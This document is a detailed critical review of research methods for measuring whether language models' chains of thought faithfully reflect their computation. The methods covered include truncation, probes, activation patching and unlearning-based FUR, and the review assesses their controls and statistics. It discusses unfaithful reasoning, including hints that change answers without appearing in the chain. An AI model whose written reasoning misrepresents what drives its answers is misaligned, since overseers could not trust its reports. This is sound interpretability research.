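NLDD = 100 × (LD for the clean chain − LD for the corrupted chain) / |LD for the clean chain|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the model preferred the correct answer more strongly after the edit.

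The study used 100 problems from each of three tasks: school word problems, matching brackets, and logic problems about invented creatures. On the word problems, the average score was about 96 for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B. On the logic problems, Gemma scored −52.5 although it was 99 per cent accurate. The researchers take this to mean that the written reasoning distracts Gemma from an answer it has already computed. But the edit also removed every later step, so Gemma may have done better because the chain was shorter.

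They define the "reasoning horizon" as the position, after the first step, where corruption has the largest average effect:

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic problems | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

According to the paper, the horizon comes 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain, and later steps contribute little. But the positions in the table range from 63 to 100 per cent. For two of the models on the logic problems, the horizon is the last step, so there are no later steps to discard.

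Another, simpler explanation for the peak is that the error is the last thing the model reads before answering, since the experiment removes everything after it, and an error late in a chain often changes a result that the answer depends on directly. The researchers acknowledge the related problem that a low score may mean either that the model barely uses a step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

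To see whether the model's internal processing changed as well, they compared activations from the clean and corrupted runs. For each run, they calculated how much the activations differed between every pair of problems, then checked whether the two patterns of differences were similar. The similarity changed little after the horizon, and they conclude that models continue to track the logic without using it in the answer. This is weak evidence, because the two runs share the question and all the steps before the edit, so we should expect some similarity even if the model isn't tracking the logic.

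### Finding the steps that matter

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, observed that intervening on a single step often has no measurable effect on the answer. They therefore removed many steps instead of one, and looked for a small set of steps that was enough to produce the correct answer.

They used five openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with its reasoning but failed in at least four of five attempts without it, which rules out most cases where the model could have answered directly. They also removed steps that stated the answer or were enough on their own to produce it, and discarded everything the model wrote after the point where an early answer was reliably correct.

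They removed steps from the remaining text one at a time while the rest still passed two checks. The model had to give the correct answer in at least four of five attempts, and the shortened text had to stay reasonably probable as a continuation of the question. The second check prevents the procedure from choosing a sentence that gives away the answer, since a model would be unlikely to write such a sentence at the start of a hard problem.

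The order in which steps are removed affects how small the final set is. Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders: a random one, one that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose from the text, and one based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each step influences the probability of later steps.

| Order of removal | Share of steps left (%) |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 18.0–30.8 |
| Random | 21.8–33.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4–42.5 |

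The ranges cover the averages for each model and set of problems. Most steps could therefore be removed even on problems that required reasoning. Using gradients to choose which steps to remove usually left a set only two to four percentage points smaller than random removal did, and random removal did better for one model on one set of problems. Gemini did worse than chance at this task when judging from the text.

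The researchers then trained probes to distinguish the steps in the final set from those they had ruled out at the start using gradients. The probes were about 80 per cent accurate or better, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the model processed each step without the preceding text. Gemini reached at most about 60 per cent, even with the full context. Since activations reflect only the text so far, they contain information about a step's importance before the model writes the steps that build on it.

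These figures may be somewhat too high, since the researchers report each probe's best test accuracy during training. The labels also come from a method that uses the model's own gradients, which could make the result circular, although the researchers repeated the experiment with other labels to check for this. The experiment shows that a classifier can recover importance from the activations, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, so the title's claim that models "know what's important" goes further than the evidence.

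### Information that a model contains but may not use

Suppose a probe finds "Cambodia" in the activations after a researcher has deleted every sentence that names it. The words "Angkor Wat" may activate a representation of the country in any model trained on text about the temple. The model could still get "riel" from a direct association with "Angkor Wat". The country would then be decodable from the activations but have no effect on the answer.

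*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* includes a bracket task, in which a model reads a string such as "[ { <" and has to name the next closing bracket. Probes on Gemma's activations identified the number of open brackets with 82 per cent accuracy, but Gemma answered none of the problems correctly. The paper calls this a "mapping gap" between what the model represents and what it can use.

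The example is less convincing than it looks. The number of open brackets doesn't determine which kind of bracket comes next, so a model could represent the number perfectly and still fail. Each written step also stated the number, and the probes read the activations at the end of the step, so they might have picked up the number from the text. A score of exactly zero is suspicious too, because random guessing among a few kinds of bracket would sometimes be right. Gemma may have had trouble with the answer format.

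Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by changing it in the activations. Cox and colleagues did this by steering the activations in the "yes" or "no" direction while the model wrote. As a control, they added random directions of the same size at right angles to the first. The probe's direction changed more answers than the random ones for every model and task. In one example about sport, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player and changed its answer to match. (Jia and Mu had much less success with steering, but their probes predicted a type of behaviour, not an answer.)

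Cox and colleagues applied the change at every token the model wrote, so it could affect the answer by altering the reasoning along the way. Their experiment shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not that, in a normal run, the model settles its answer before the reasoning and carries it through unchanged. Changing only the activations at the last token of the prompt would test that more directly. In a reasoning model they also tried, neither the probe's direction nor the random directions changed many answers.

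### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one that the model produced on a different input. In the clean run, the model reads the question about Angkor Wat and answers "riel". In the corrupted run, the question names the Colosseum instead, and the model answers "euro". In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum question, but the researcher replaces the activation at one token and one layer with the corresponding activation from the clean run. If "riel" becomes more probable, the activation from the clean run carries information that can affect the answer.

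Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use two quantities from causal analysis to describe the result:

total effect = *p*(clean) − *p*(corrupted),
indirect effect = *p*(patched) − *p*(corrupted),

where *p* is the probability of the original answer in each run. If the probability of "riel" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.40 in the patched run, the total effect is 0.89 and the indirect effect is 0.39. That one activation then restores 44 per cent of what the change of landmark took away.

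This result would not show that the model looked up Cambodia. The activation at "Angkor Wat" represents both the temple and its country, and transplanting all of it would also raise the probability of "riel" in a model that associates the temple directly with the currency. A patching test for the deleted step would have to transplant only the part that represents the country.

For instance, the researcher could delete every mention of Cambodia from the reasoning and confirm that the model still answers "riel". They could then subtract the average activations for many Cambodian landmarks from the average for many Thai ones, and add the difference to the activations in the edited run. If the model finds the currency through the country, its answer should change to "baht". An equally large random change should leave the answer as "riel".

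Even this could have another explanation, because the average for Thai landmarks might include a direct association with the baht. The researcher could check by making the same change while asking for the country's capital. If the answer switches from Phnom Penh to Bangkok, the change has probably altered the model's representation of the country rather than only making "baht" a more likely answer.

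A successful test would show that the model worked out the country after the deletion. To learn whether it had also done so before the deletion, the researcher would need to patch the unedited run, changing the activations at "Angkor Wat" in one test and at the written word "Cambodia" in another. If only the second change affects the answer, the model was reading the country from its own text. Brauer and colleagues came fairly close to this kind of test when they transplanted stored information between rows of dots, but they moved all the information stored at the dots and did not delete a step.

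Patching can also miss a computation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, note that networks contain backup circuits, which can take over when an intervention disables the usual one. An unchanged answer after patching is therefore ambiguous for much the same reason as one after deletion. They also cite evidence that a patch can change the output through features other than the ones a researcher meant to change.

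Chen and colleagues tested whether prompting a model to reason changes its internal state in a way that helps it answer. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at a time. They took features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt and inserted them into a run with a plain prompt. This raised the probability of the correct answer to school word problems in Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

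The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples and the plain prompt contained none. The researchers took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The transplanted features might therefore carry what the model picked up from the examples, such as the expected form of the answer, rather than anything computed by reasoning. Randomly chosen features also carried useful information, so the benefit did not depend on the few that differed most between the prompts.

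### Patching as a measure of faithfulness

Yeo and colleagues use patching to compare an answer with its explanation, much as CC-SHAP uses Shapley values. They patch one token and layer at a time and record the indirect effect on the answer in a table with a row for each token and a column for each layer. They make a second table for the explanation, averaging the effects over its tokens. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is high when the answer and the explanation depend on the same tokens and layers.

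They preferred patching to Shapley values because masking random tokens produces inputs unlike the model's usual ones. As a check, they used pairs of statements, one sensible and one not, that differed in only a few words. Those words should matter most to a model that tells the statements apart. Shapley values gave them more weight than the other words in only 12 per cent of the cases that used the sensible statement, while patching did so in nearly 95 per cent.

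The design of this comparison favours patching. The clean and corrupted runs differ only in those words, so restoring the activations there is bound to have a large effect. The comparison is better evidence for using natural replacement words instead of random noise than for using patching to measure importance. With noise, the model gave the two possible answers similar probabilities, as though it could no longer do the task, whereas with replacement words it switched to the other answer.

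Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, each in a base version and a chat version trained to follow instructions. The table shows their results on 100 commonsense questions, with both scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Causal Faithfulness | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 13 | 62 |
| 2B chat | 25 | 74 |
| 9B | 18 | 35 |
| 9B chat | 39 | 89 |
| 27B | 34 | 40 |
| 27B chat | 37 | 15 |

The chat models scored higher on Causal Faithfulness at every size, though the difference was small for the largest. CC-SHAP ranked the 27B chat model last, while Causal Faithfulness ranked it second. At least one of the scores must therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness for that model, but the experiment doesn't show which.

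The model in this study wrote its explanations after the answer and could see the answer while writing them. The results therefore don't directly apply to a chain of thought, where the explanation comes first and can affect the answer. Yeo and colleagues accept that no such score can establish complete faithfulness, since that would require reverse-engineering the whole network.

The score also doesn't depend on what the explanation says. Suppose a model gets "riel" by direct association and then writes that Angkor Wat is in Cambodia and Cambodia uses the riel. The activations at "Angkor Wat" could strongly affect both the answer and the explanation in the same layers. The score would then be high, and just as high as if the model had looked up the country.

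## Removing a reasoning step from the parameters

If "Siem Reap is in Cambodia" is deleted from a model's chain of thought, the model can still recall the fact from its parameters. Tutek and colleagues instead try to remove the fact from the parameters. They train the model to make the sentence less likely, then ask it for the answer without showing it any written reasoning. If the answer changes, they infer that the model had been using the fact internally, and that the sentence therefore described part of its computation.

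In the Parametric Faithfulness Framework, a researcher changes a model's parameters to target the content of an explanation, checks that the change did little else, and compares the original model with the changed one. Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), the version introduced with the framework, unlearns one sentence at a time.

### The procedure

Suppose the currency question offers four options: the riel, the baht, the dong and the kip. FUR then works as follows:

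1. The model answers directly. It also writes a chain of thought and answers again. The question counts only if the two answers agree.
2. Software splits the chain into sentences and skips any with fewer than two tokens from content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers).
3. The researcher trains a copy of the model for five rounds to make one sentence less likely.
4. The copy answers the question directly, with no chain of thought.
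5. The researcher returns to the original model and repeats steps 3 and 4 with the next sentence.

The edited copy of the model has to answer without the chain of thought because it could otherwise read "Cambodia" there, even if its parameters no longer contained the fact. The question stays in the prompt, as it does in a text edit.

The training uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), an existing unlearning method. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, reuse FUR and write out its loss. Let ρ be the probability that the copy gives the sentence in its original context, divided by the probability that the original model gives it there. For one sentence, the loss is

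(2/β) ln(1 + ρ^β), with β = 0.1.

Training lowers this loss by lowering ρ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the sentence's log-probability is 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). It is 1 at the start, when ρ = 1, and falls to 0.40 by the time the sentence is a million times less likely. Minimising the log-probability itself would keep this gradient at 1 throughout, with more risk of damaging the model.

A second loss term, weighted equally with the first, protects the model's other abilities. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's predictions and the original model's on four sentences from other chains. Training changes only the second matrix in each layer's feed-forward block (MLP), because earlier research had found that this matrix stores facts. The loss covers only content words. When Tutek and colleagues included every word, the models often lost the ability to write reasoning at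 all.

### Checks and scores

Two checks show whether the unlearning worked as intended. Efficacy is the relative fall in the sentence's probability, adjusted for length:

efficacy = (*p*(before) − *p*(after)) / *p*(before).

Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that the copy still answers as the original model did. If the probability of "Siem Reap is in Cambodia" falls from 0.60 to 0.30, and 19 of the 20 answers stay the same, efficacy is 0.50 and specificity is 0.95. Tutek and colleagues don't aim for an efficacy of 1, because a model that can never write a particular ordinary sentence would probably write badly in general.

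There are also two faithfulness scores. The soft score applies to one sentence and is the probability that the original answer *y* loses:

soft score = *p*(*y* before) − *p*(*y* after).

The hard score applies to the whole chain. It is 1 if unlearning any of the sentences changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. In this invented example, the model gives "riel" a probability of 0.80 before unlearning:

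| Unlearned sentence | Probability of "riel" after | Soft score | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angkor Wat is near Siem Reap | 0.84 | −0.04 | riel |
| Siem Reap is in Cambodia | 0.35 | 0.45 | baht |
| Cambodia's official currency is the riel | 0.60 | 0.20 | riel |
| So the answer is the riel | 0.30 | 0.50 | baht |

The chain's hard score is 1. Sun and colleagues add a finer score, the share of sentences that change the answer when unlearned, which here is 2/4 = 0.5. The soft score can be negative when unlearning a sentence makes the original answer more likely, as in the first row.

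It is not entirely clear how FUR adjusts efficacy for length. The printed formula multiplies the probabilities of the sentence's *T* tokens and divides by *T*, but *T* cancels in the efficacy ratio. Under this formula, an efficacy of 46 per cent could mean that each token in a 20-token sentence had become only 3 per cent less likely. But the reported efficacies level off at about 80 per cent however strong the training is, so the software probably averages over the tokens in some other way.

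### What unlearning did to the answers

Tutek and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, such as whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sports asks whether statements about sport are plausible. These tasks hardly require written reasoning. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 10 points or more in only one of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and it lowered accuracy in two.

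Efficacy ranged from 19 to 72 per cent and specificity from 95 to 99.5 per cent. Accuracy on MMLU, which the researchers used to check general ability, changed by at most 0.3 points.

For comparison, they also ran a version of the inserted-mistake test. The table shows the percentage of chains in which at least one sentence changed the answer, first for FUR and then for inserted mistakes:

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 mini |
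|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.58 / 16.15 | 64.41 / 31.07 | 40.00 / 31.58 | 39.05 / 27.62 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.33 / 18.04 | 68.60 / 45.93 | 60.00 / 35.68 | 46.15 / 38.46 |
| Sports | 29.31 / 29.89 | 64.88 / 65.48 | 45.26 / 36.84 | 53.99 / 52.15 |
| StrategyQA | 30.65 / 32.26 | 71.02 / 48.30 | 48.19 / 30.21 | 22.22 / 49.74 |

FUR changed more answers than the inserted-mistake test in 12 of the 16 cases. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. But the tests differ in other ways besides whether they change the text or the parameters. The model answers with the chain in its context in the inserted-mistake test, and without one in FUR. Also, Lanham and colleagues had the model write the rest of the chain again after the mistake, while Tutek and colleagues replaced only the chosen sentence and kept the later ones. In their example about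 Eminem, the false sentence calls him a talented mathematician, but the chain still ends by contrasting clever rhymes about numbers with solving complex mathematical problems. The model could easily follow that ending and ignore the mistake.

The score also depends on how strongly the researchers train against each sentence. They chose a learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, by testing several on 30 questions. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge:

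| Learning rate | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Chains with a changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.000003 | 3.3 | 99.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.000005 | 13.1 | 98.9 | 20.0 |
| 0.00001 | 35.2 | 97.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.00003 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| 0.00005 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.0 |

For each model and dataset, the researchers used the rate with the highest efficacy that kept specificity at about 95 per cent or more. This rule may explain Phi-3's low score on StrategyQA, which was 16.7 per cent on the 30 questions. The next higher rate gave 53.3 per cent, above the inserted-mistake score, but specificity fell to 92.8 per cent. The limit set for side effects therefore partly determines which test changes more answers.

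Efficacy and the hard score had a correlation of about 0.93 across all the learning rates, models and datasets. Tutek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, since more thorough unlearning changes more answers. But a higher learning rate also does more damage elsewhere, as the falling specificity shows, so the correlation would probably be high even if the sentences had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Some answers must also have been close to changing already, since 2 of the 30 in the first row of the table changed with almost no unlearning.

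### Changed reasoning and human ratings

Tutek and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote after unlearning. They selected cases in which the direct answer and the answer after a new chain of thought had both changed to the same option. GPT-4o mini classified the old and new chains as supporting different answers in 67 to 94 per cent of these cases, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers conclude that unlearning often changes the reasoning itself as well as the final choice.

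This result is less informative than it seems because the sample included only new chains that had led to a different answer, and most such chains should support a different answer. Including the cases where only the direct answer changed would show how often a parameter change that alters the answer also alters the reasoning.

In a separate study, 15 master's and doctoral students familiar with language processing volunteered to rate, from 1 to 5, how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer. The ratings' correlation with the soft score was only 0.15, or 0.27 excluding sentences whose removal made the answer more likely. Tutek and colleagues conclude that people do not find the important steps plausible and that models may need special training to write reasoning that is both faithful and plausible.

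A weak correlation between importance and plausibility fits Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, but it doesn't show that people found the important sentences implausible. The correlation would also have been weak if they had rated nearly every sentence highly. Its size is uncertain too, because each sentence had only one rater and the sample left out sentences that changed the answer's probability by less than 0.25.

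### What a changed answer implies

In principle, FUR can distinguish two of the three imaginary models that had the same flip rate after a text edit. If a researcher makes each model unlearn only the step "So the country is Cambodia", Model X, which looks up the country internally, should no longer be able to derive "riel", while Model Z, which links the temple directly to the currency, should be unaffected. The test concerns only latent reasoning because both models answer without a chain of thought in their context.

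The sentence that names the country is the most useful one for this purpose. Unlearning "So the answer is the riel" trains the model against "riel" in a context that contains the question, and FUR then tests the model on that same question, so Z's answer could change as easily as X's. The link is less direct because the models answer with an option letter, but Tutek and colleagues describe no rule for excluding sentences that state the answer. Since the hard score needs only one changed answer, such a sentence can make a whole chain count as faithful.

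Here too, an unchanged answer may mean that the training didn't remove the fact, that the model had another valid route to the answer, or that the chain was unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore call the score a lower bound on faithfulness, assuming that each changed answer comes from a valid intervention. If some answers change only because training disturbed the parameters, true faithfulness could be lower than the score.

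Specificity is a weak safeguard against this because a chain has several sentences, and unlearning each one could change the answer. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, specificity averaged 98.3 per cent, so unlearning one sentence changed an unrelated answer 1.7 per cent of the time. If the changes were independent, the chance of at least one over eight sentences, about the average for that dataset, would be 1 − 0.983⁸, or 13 per cent.

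The changes were also concentrated in a minority of chains. Unlearning a single sentence changed Llama 3 8B's answer on ARC-Challenge 19.8 per cent of the time. If these changes were scattered at random, more than 80 per cent of chains would contain at least one, but only 39.6 per cent did. In those chains, roughly half of the sentences changed the answer when unlearned. Perhaps several sentences depended on the same fact, or the model was so unsure of some answers that almost any change to its parameters would alter them.

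Specificity also misses damage to related knowledge, because it is measured on unrelated questions. Training against "Siem Reap is in Cambodia" might weaken all of the model's knowledge about Cambodia, and 20 unrelated science questions would not reveal it. Efficacy is similarly limited because it measures the probability of one sentence in one context. The model might still answer "Cambodia" when asked where Siem Reap is. Asking a few questions like this after unlearning, along with some about Cambodia's capital or neighbours, would show more directly what the model had lost.

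FUR studies only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Tutek and colleagues impose this requirement because they think it is needed to be confident that the model uses the same reasoning in both cases. But a model could reach "riel" by association when it answers directly and by reading its own steps when it writes them. The requirement also excludes every question on which writing out the steps changed the answer, and these are the clearest cases of a model depending on its text.

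In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied FUR to chains in which a hint had changed the model's answer without appearing in the text. When Llama 3 8B answered OpenBookQA questions with black squares marking the suggested option, its direct answer never matched its answer after such a chain, so the rule that the two must match excluded every chain.

FUR also misses information that influences the model's reasoning but never appears in the chain, as Sun and colleagues point out. A chain could have a hard score of 1 because one sentence reflects the model's computation, and still leave out the main reason for the answer.

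### Unlearning sentences that shouldn't matter

A direct way to measure the side effects is to unlearn something irrelevant. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, a follow-up at the student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They repeated FUR on the same four datasets and added two controls. In one, they replaced the target sentence with a sentence of similar length from elsewhere in the dataset that shared as few content words with it as possible. In the other, they shuffled the target sentence's words.

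The first control measures how often an answer changes when the model unlearns something unrelated. The second measures how much of the effect comes from suppressing the words, regardless of what the sentence means. The table gives the percentage of chains whose answer changed, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Original sentence | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
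| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

For the 8B model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence therefore changed the answer in well over half as many cases as unlearning the real one. In one example, the model was asked which object refracts light and chose eyeglasses. Unlearning the sentence "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light" changed the answer, but so did unlearning an irrelevant sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

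Mitsuhashi and colleagues propose subtracting the control from the original score, which leaves 14.2 points for the 8B model. This may be too low an estimate, because a question that changes under the control could also depend on the real sentence. If *F* is the original score and *C* the control, and if side effects and the loss of the sentence's content act independently, then the content changes the answer in a share

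(*F* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

of chains. For the 8B model this gives 0.142/0.779, or 18 per cent. The same calculation gives 40 per cent for the 3B model and 2 per cent for the 70B model. The original score for the 8B model is about 2.6 times what simple subtraction leaves, and about twice the estimate from this formula.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between tasks. On Sports, the 3B model scored 63.1 per cent with the original sentence and 62.5 per cent with an irrelevant one. On ARC-Challenge, it scored 68.2 per cent with the original sentence, 36.4 per cent with an irrelevant one and 56.6 per cent with the original words shuffled, so most of the original sentence's extra effect came from suppressing its words, regardless of their order. For the 8B model, shuffled words changed only slightly more answers on average than irrelevant sentences did, so most of the extra effect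 required the words in their original order. This is better evidence that unlearning affected the fact.

The controls also cast doubt on the evidence from rewritten chains. Mitsuhashi and colleagues scored the overlap in wording between the 8B model's chains before and after unlearning, with 1 meaning identical texts. The average was 0.35 after unlearning the original sentence and 0.48 after unlearning an irrelevant one. Because even irrelevant unlearning changed the chains a great deal, a different chain is not a reliable sign that unlearning removed a particular fact.

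Scores rose with the number of sentences, both for FUR and for the controls, as one would expect if each sentence is another opportunity for a side effect. FUR offers even more opportunities than there are sentences, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues count a change after any of the five rounds of training. Comparing a short chain with a long one therefore requires a control of the same length for each.

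The shuffled-word control might also remove some of the fact, because a model may be able to infer the original sentence from its shuffled words. The researchers acknowledge that some sentences change the parameters more than others. A fairer control would match the size of the parameter change as well as the length of the sentence.

The 70B model's result needs the most caution. On StrategyQA, both controls changed 29.7 per cent of answers, more than the 25.0 per cent changed by the original sentences. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that large models have more alternative routes to an answer, so unlearning one fact makes little difference. That would fit the evidence that larger models depend less on their written steps. But the researchers used the 8B model's learning rates for the 70B model without tuning them, although Tutek and colleagues had found that models respond differently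 to the same rate. Mitsuhashi and colleagues write that weak unlearning does not explain their results, but they give no separate efficacy figure for the 70B model.

### Later uses of the method

Studies that use FUR without these controls are hard to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava found that, for every task and kind of hint, at least half of the chains they could test from Llama 3.2 3B contained a faithful step. They use this to argue that a chain can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. But in the follow-up, irrelevant sentences alone changed the answer for about 42 per cent of the same model's chains on both OpenBookQA and StrategyQA. Those prompts contained no hints, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a score of 50 per cent may be only slightly above what side effects would produce.

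Zaman and Srivastava also found that FUR and a text edit can rank models differently. Gemma 3 4B had relatively high scores when they replaced its chain with dots and relatively low scores on FUR, while the Llama models tended to show the reverse. Llama 3 8B's low dot scores came largely from empty or broken chains, so this part of the contrast may have little to do with faithfulness.

Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on one measure, then checked whether the others improved. They sampled 40 chains per question from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored them, and trained each model to prefer the highest-scoring chain. Training on text-edit scores raised the FUR score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on FUR raised text-edit and CC-SHAP scores in 47 of 55. They conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness are linked, and that training on FUR gives more consistent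 gains.

The second conclusion depends on which cases they count. They left out the results for Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA's logic questions under one of the two training methods, where training on FUR lowered four of the five other scores. Including those cases makes the total 48 of 60, or 80 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the other direction. The gains were also small. On OpenBookQA, training directly on FUR raised the share of sentences that changed the answer by about 5 percentage points on average.

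The link between the two kinds of measure is more convincing, but it doesn't show that either detects faithfulness. Low-confidence answers are more likely to change after both text edits and unlearning, so training that altered confidence could move both scores together. Repeating the experiment with irrelevant sentences would show whether training had made the answers more dependent on their reasoning or only easier to disturb.

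### Arithmetic and reasoning models

All of these FUR experiments use multiple-choice questions in words, mostly about facts. Tutek and colleagues chose such tasks because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. Sun and colleagues explain that numbers and operators appear in many other calculations, so suppressing them doesn't reliably remove the knowledge behind one step and may disrupt the same operations elsewhere.

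In the duck problem, for example, the step "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" contains no special fact that a researcher could remove. Training against it might only make the model less likely to write "9", or it might damage the model's ability to subtract in general. In the second case, a changed answer would show that the model needs subtraction to solve the problem, but not that it performed this step. Much of the evidence from text edits comes from mathematics, so FUR can't easily check those results.

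None of these studies reports FUR scores for a model trained to reason at length. Zaman and Srivastava repeated several of their other tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, but gave no FUR results for either.

One obstacle is that FUR is slow. Sun and colleagues report that it takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 4 seconds for inserting a mistake and 0.04 seconds for truncation. In the original FUR experiments, each sentence took roughly 36 seconds. At that speed, a chain of 144 sentences, the average in the mathematics experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, would take nearly an hour and a half on a small model.

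The hard score would also be uninformative for such a chain. If unlearning any one sentence changed an unrelated answer 2 per cent of the time, and these changes were independent, 144 sentences would produce at least one change more than 90 per cent of the time. Almost every long chain would then count as faithful, regardless of content. It would be more informative to compare the share of sentences whose unlearning changes the answer with the same share for irrelevant sentences. But FUR would exclude many problems that need a long chain, because the model's direct answer would be wrong.

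## Do the tests recognise explanations known to be unfaithful?

Since unlearning an irrelevant sentence can change an answer, a faithfulness test may be reacting to something other than faithfulness. Researchers could check this by running each test on explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, but they have no reliable collection of these for ordinary chains of thought. Human readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, so Parcalabescu and Frank consider a human study impossible at present. Whether the answer is correct doesn't settle whether the reasoning was faithful either. Sun and colleagues therefore treat all existing scores as proxies and claim only to measure how much the proxies agree.

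### How far the tests disagree

Parcalabescu and Frank had no labels for which explanations were faithful, so they could only compare the tests with one another across their 11 models and five tasks. On one task, Llama 2 7B's highest score, 65 per cent, came from a test that inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Its lowest, 1 per cent, came from a test that suggests an answer in the prompt and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the suggestion's influence. The two scores are compatible because the first test was applied to explanations written after the answer and the second to chains of thought.

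Some of the disagreement arises only because the paraphrase test counts an unchanged answer as faithful, while the other three tests count a changed answer as faithful. The table converts all four scores to flip rates (how often the answer changed) for a task about judging causes, on which guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Truncation (%) | Inserted mistake (%) | Filler (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
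|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25 | 24 | 51 | 42 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 18 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 27 | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 34 | 37 | 49 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 24 | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Falcon 7B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Falcon 7B chat | 28 | 33 | 36 | 31 |
| Falcon 40B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Falcon 40B chat | 18 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| GPT-2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

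For most of the models, rewording the chain of thought on this task changed about as many answers as replacing it with dots. No model was more than 59 per cent accurate with a chain of thought, so all four edits may be measuring how easily a model changes an answer that is close to a guess. The edits' effects were less alike on other tasks. On one about ambiguous pronouns, replacing the chain with dots changed 78 per cent of Falcon 7B chat's answers, while rewording it changed 14 per cent.

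Parcalabescu and Frank also checked whether CC-SHAP, their test comparing what the answer and the explanation depend on, agrees with the other tests on individual examples. The correlations ranged from −0.44 to 0.44, and many were close to zero. In a later study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava found that other tests rated as faithful many of the chains that a hint test had flagged as unfaithful. In some models, they rated more than half of the flagged chains as faithful.

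Disagreement like this shows that the tests don't all measure the same quantity on the same scale, so no single percentage can represent a model's faithfulness. It can't show which test is wrong, or whether any of them is right. Even if the tests agreed, that would prove little more, since several could share the same fault.

### Two explanations for the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create the missing labels by editing facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", they would edit one copy of the model to give Berlin as the capital and another to give London. Both copies should answer "No", but the explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" fits only the first. A good faithfulness test run on the first copy should therefore score that explanation higher than "No, because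 London is the capital of France".

They call the share of pairs on which a test does this its causal diagnosticity. For *n* pairs, with *ε*ᵢ the faithful explanation, *ε*′ᵢ the unfaithful one and F the test's score,

D(F) = (1/*n*) Σ 1[F(*ε*ᵢ) > F(*ε*′ᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark has four tasks. Fact checking uses questions like the one about Paris. In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", and it can answer France because each city is its country's capital or merely because each city is in its country. In object counting, the model might count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two, even if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. The multi-hop task changes one of several facts that a question depends on. For example, Genghis Khan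 has more children than Julius Caesar, who has three, whether Genghis Khan has seven or eleven.

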